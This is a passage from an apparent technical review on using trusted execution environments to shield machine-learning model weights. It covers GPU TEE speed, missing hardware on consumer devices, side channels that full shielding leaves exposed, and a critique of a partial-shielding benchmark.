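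Nvidia has sold data-centre graphics cards with a TEE since the H100 in 2023. The weights stay on the card after loading, and the protected machine encrypts the data that travels between the processor and the card. In tests by Li, Ma and Yan, a protected Nvidia H20 was about 37 times as fast as Intel's TDX without a graphics card. This comparison measures the speed gained by adding the card. Measuring how much the protection slows the card down would require running the same card with its TEE switched off.

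A firm whose customers have such cards has little reason to split or disguise its model for speed. But the attacks by Chuang's and Hornetz's groups show that the card is still only as trustworthy as its attestation and the processor it works with.

Elsewhere, including on consumer graphics cards, suitable hardware is often missing. Arm's successor to TrustZone would make protected virtual machines a standard feature, but Moon and colleagues could find no real hardware with it in early 2025. Chuang and colleagues describe TEEs moving from PCs to servers, and some PCs have lost related protections too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* that AMD disabled memory encryption on consumer Ryzen processors through a firmware update but kept it on the Pro versions. Without memory encryption, anyone who can tap the memory can read its contents directly, though memory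 encryption alone is not a TEE.

Partial shielding is most useful on phones and PCs, because their TEEs are small and cannot use the accelerator. But the owners of these devices may be the attackers, so the schemes depend most on the TEE where physical attacks are easiest to attempt.

### What full shielding still reveals

Even an unbroken TEE reveals more than the app's answers. The owner can measure how long each answer takes, how much memory the TEE uses and how much power the phone draws, and can estimate the number of weights fairly well from the size of the encrypted file. Of these, an attacker who can only send queries over the internet would see at most the response time, made less precise by network delays. Commercial TEEs, unlike HOP, generally do not hide running time or memory accesses.

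The experiments on partial shielding do not cover these attacks. Zhang and colleagues did not attack a real TEE, so they assumed in their benchmark that full shielding was equivalent to query-only access. A relative accuracy of 1 therefore means that a design exposed nothing useful beyond what a perfect TEE would.

If one attacker in ten could break the TEE and read everything in it, the average surrogate accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 would be 0.9 × 15.41 + 0.1 × 81.63, or about 22%, based on the benchmark's query-only and white-box results. The relative accuracy would then be 1.43, but the benchmark would still give full shielding a score of 1.00. The harm could be greater than this rough estimate because the successful attacker could sell copies to the other nine.

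Full shielding is still a sensible reference point for comparing designs. With the same TEE, the owner of a partially shielded model can measure the same kinds of side effects and also see the offloaded weights and the TEE's traffic with the graphics processor. Partial shielding may have one advantage because it can keep less software inside the TEE. Moon and colleagues had to add a virtual machine and a driver to the code that must be free of exploitable bugs, and they worked hard to trim both. A benchmark that treats the TEE as perfect cannot measure whether a smaller trusted program would be safer in practice.
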